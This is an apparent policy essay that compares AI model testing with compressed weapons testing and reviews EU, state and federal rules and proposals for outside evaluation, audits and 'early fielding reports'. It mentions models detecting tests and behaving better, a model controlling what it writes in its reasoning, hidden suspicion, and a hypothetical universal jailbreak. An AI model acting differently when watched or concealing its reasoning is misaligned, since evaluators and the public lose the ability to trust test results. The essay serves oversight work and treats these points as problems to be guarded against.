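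Competition with China is a more serious objection. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That is a good reason to avoid open-ended delays, but a company can hold back a release for four weeks without slowing development if it trains its next model in the meantime. Its customers would get each model four weeks later, but the delay wouldn't grow from one model to the next.

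AI is harder to test than most weapons because a model may detect a test and behave better. Evaluators therefore also need data from ordinary use. Auditors found little such data for urgently needed equipment in Iraq and Afghanistan. AI companies have less excuse for missing data because they can log much of what their models do, although privacy limits what they can show outsiders.

### What the current rules secure

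If the comparison is sound, good rules for AI should protect the things that weapons testers lose under deadline pressure. Rules now exist in Europe and three US states:

| | Time | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU code of practice** | 20 business days as a guide | Expected for evaluators | Outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Mainly to regulators |
| **California SB 53** | No | No | No | Yes |
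| **New York RAISE Act** | No | No | A state office oversees the law, but no outside tests | Yes |
| **Illinois SB 315** | No minimum before release | For auditors, from 2028 | Yearly outside audit, from 2028 | Yes, with rules for audit results |

#### The European code

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers may show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Besides the guideline of 20 business days, its safety commitments call for developers to give evaluators enough access to do their work.

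Developers who sign the code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. An online summary titled *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions. A developer may skip the evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if the developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator.

The exemption for similar models makes sense for small updates. But similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, which may miss changes in behavior such as GPT-6 Astra's greater control over what it writes in its reasoning.

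The other exemption, for developers that can't find a suitable evaluator, could reward a developer for starting its search too late. The think tank interface wanted the code to allow this exemption only after a four-week search. That search plus 20 business days of testing would take about eight weeks, longer than the gap between many releases, so in practice developers would need standing agreements with evaluators instead of a new search for each model. The think tank also proposed that the EU's AI Office accredit evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to claim that nobody suitable exists.

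The code is voluntary, but the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying law on August 2, 2026, with powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers may comply with the law in other ways, so the 20 days are not a legal minimum.

#### California, New York and Illinois

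The California Legislature wrote SB 53 mainly to make developers publish information. *California SB 53* (2025) states its intent as "to create more transparency". Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the report must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and the involvement of third-party evaluators, "if any", so a company that invites no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

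California lawmakers considered amendments requiring yearly outside audits of AI developers, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, not whether the protocols were adequate. The final law does not require these audits.

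New York made a similar choice. The final RAISE Act omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's required safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. The main addition is an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers pay assessments that help fund oversight. This is a promising way to pay for testers too, because no single company could punish the office by taking its business elsewhere.

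Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. A company that newly qualifies as large has at least 90 days before the requirement applies, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

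A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's general practices than its individual models. At Anthropic's recent pace, a developer would release about ten models between audits, and most would be in use before the auditor arrived. The auditor could still find that the company routinely gave outside testers too little time, and recommend a change. But Illinois law sets no minimum testing period, so a developer could pass its audit and still give an evaluator only three days to test a model.

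MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that only state attorneys general can enforce these three laws, so people harmed by a model can't sue under them.

### Voluntary audits and the Amodei plan

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31, 2027.

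Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In a compressed weapons program, by contrast, testing starts late but must still end on schedule. The AI audits have a start date and nobody has to cut them short, but several models could be released before the auditors produce any results. The companies must also hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so the auditors may have little to check at first.

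The accord leaves open how independent the auditors will be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair. Groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen objected more broadly, in a letter to the Senate posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory audits and government standards.

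#### What Amodei proposes

Amodei's November essay accepts much of that argument. It outlines a federal law with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), government agencies or organizations they license would run mandatory tests. The government could block training, internal use, or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

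The Pentagon's test office has no such veto. The power to veto internal use matters because an AI system, like a weapon fielded early, may start doing real work months before it is tested for public launch.

The proposal is also strong on access, because evaluators inside a company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. They could see training records and logs that testers with only API access lack. Amodei writes that Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. The law would need to protect their right to publish, or much of what they learn might never become public.

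Amodei also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That is about 43 to 64 working days, enough for two or three consecutive evaluations of 20 business days each. Outside testers would benefit only if they had access from the start of the wait. Anthropic's own wait lasts 14 days, which includes ten working days, as many as METR had with Mythos 5.1. Amodei calls it an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

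If each new model would have sped up work on the next, the delays from a wait of this kind can add up across generations. The proposal is meant to slow that process, but a company that waited alone could fall steadily behind. This is the best argument for a rule that covers every developer. Amodei makes a related point: "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

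#### The charge of regulatory capture

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals.

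There are reasons to be suspicious of Anthropic. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In October, a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) judges it much weaker than a bill already before Congress in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and argues that it could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release.

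The charge fits the November plan less well, because a company trying to protect itself would not normally ask for a government power to block its own training runs. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei opposing any weakening of liability law and arguing that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees with both positions but calls Anthropic's best safety standards "woefully inadequate".

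Motives are hard to establish, so it may be more useful to look at who controls the testing process, as Warren and Norcross did when they asked the Pentagon whether defense companies had helped choose which programs left the test office's oversight list. AI developers have captured the process, whatever they intended, if they choose their evaluators, write the thresholds or decide which models count as new. A rule proposed by a company can still be sound if a public body makes these decisions. Lawmakers can also reduce the cost to small rivals by covering only the largest developers.

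### The bills before Congress

Congress has three main bills to consider. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | Who tests | Power to block | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAFE AI Act** | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Binding safety standards, possible limits on growth in capabilities |
| **MONITOR Act** | Independent verification organizations | Yes, through approval before release | A licensing system |
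| **FRONTIER Act (revised)** | Independent verification organizations | Yes | No binding federal safety standards |

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would do the most for evaluators' access and independence. Its evaluators would work for the government and test models before internal use as well as before release. Under the other two bills, independence would depend on how verification organizations are chosen and paid. If developers choose and pay them directly, these organizations will have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in the White House accord.

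A minimum testing period may matter less than it seems. Hashim and colleagues mention none in any of the bills, and Section 4171 doesn't set one for a weapon's operational test. It protects the test by making full production wait for the director's report. Under an approval system like MONITOR's, a developer that gave testers three days would risk a refusal, so it would have a reason to start testing earlier. The pressure to meet the launch date would then fall on the officials who approve the model, and they would need enough staff to resist it.

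According to Hashim and colleagues, MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A written rule would still be an improvement, because developers and testers could plan around it and outsiders could check whether officials had followed it.

The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, partly addressed the worry about small companies. Its duties varied with developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have set uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ from state to state. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits.

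Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. At one release every five weeks, Anthropic alone would announce about 15 models in that time. The Act also may not become law. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation.

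### An early fielding report for an AI model

Even a strong law will probably allow some models into use before outside testing is complete. One way to disclose this is a report like the Pentagon's early fielding report, in which testers tell Congress what they know so far.

Suppose a developer plans to give outside testers 20 business days with a new model but releases it after eight. An early fielding report might contain the following:

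| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Version** | Testers had an earlier checkpoint, and customers have a later one with new filters |
| **Testing completed** | Eight of 20 business days |
| **Harmful actions in long tasks** | None in 150 trials, out of 600 planned |
| **Awareness of the test** | The model voiced suspicion in 100 of the 150 trials |
| **Safeguards** | Testers found one universal jailbreak, and have not checked the developer's fix |
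| **Hacking ability** | Not tested |
| **Access refused** | Logs of the model's use inside the company |
| **Remaining work** | Testers will finish within 12 business days if they keep their access |

After eight days of testing and 150 clean trials, the true rate of harmful actions could be anywhere from zero to 2.0%, at 95% confidence. Six hundred clean trials would have lowered the upper bound to 0.5%. If testers count only the 50 trials in which the model voiced no suspicion, the bound rises to 5.8%, and the model may have hidden its suspicion in some of those. The report should give all these figures, along with the scale of use. If customers run 100,000 similar tasks a day, a rate of 2% would mean 2,000 harmful actions daily.

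The report would not need to give a single verdict on the model, since the one given on the Predator was a poor guide to its usefulness. A hospital that wants help with paperwork and a bank that plans to give the model control of its computers need different parts of the evidence.

#### Who would write it

The outside testers should write the report, and a public body such as CAISI or the EU's AI Office should publish it. The developer could attach comments but not edit the text, just as the Secretary of Defense may comment on the test office's report. If no outsider had tested the model, the public body would write a short report to disclose that. Otherwise a developer could avoid an unfavorable report by not inviting outside testers.

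Some findings would help attackers, so the details of a jailbreak belong in a confidential annex. The public report should still state that testers found a jailbreak and whether they have checked the fix. Even DOT&E's short public summaries on the anti-torpedo system showed how little the trials had established.

California, New York and Illinois already require developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Lawmakers there could also require developers to attach the evaluators' own signed account. This would add little burden, and the company's description of its outside tests would no longer be the only one.

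#### What would trigger it

Four events should trigger a report:

- A developer releases a substantially new model, or lets its own staff use it widely, before outsiders have had 20 business days to test it.
- The released version or its safeguards differ materially from what outsiders tested.
- A tester declines to give an assessment because of too little time or access.
- A developer relies on an exemption from outside testing.

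The first trigger alone would have covered every release since late 2025 with a testing time published in working days or weeks, because none of those tests lasted longer than two weeks. That many reports could become a formality that nobody reads. A shorter minimum for small updates would help, as long as someone other than the developer decides which updates are small.

Test reports on AI models need a stricter deadline than those on weapons. The report on the anti-torpedo system came two months after the carrier sailed, and in two months an AI developer might already have replaced the model. Testers could publish a two-page version on the day of release, using the results they already have, and a full version when they finish.

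The report would also need consequences, or the unfinished tests might never happen. A regulator could limit an early release to a set number of customers or to vetted ones, and let that permission lapse if the developer didn't allow testers to finish. This works only while the developer controls the model, so if it plans to release the weights, the remaining tests have to come first.
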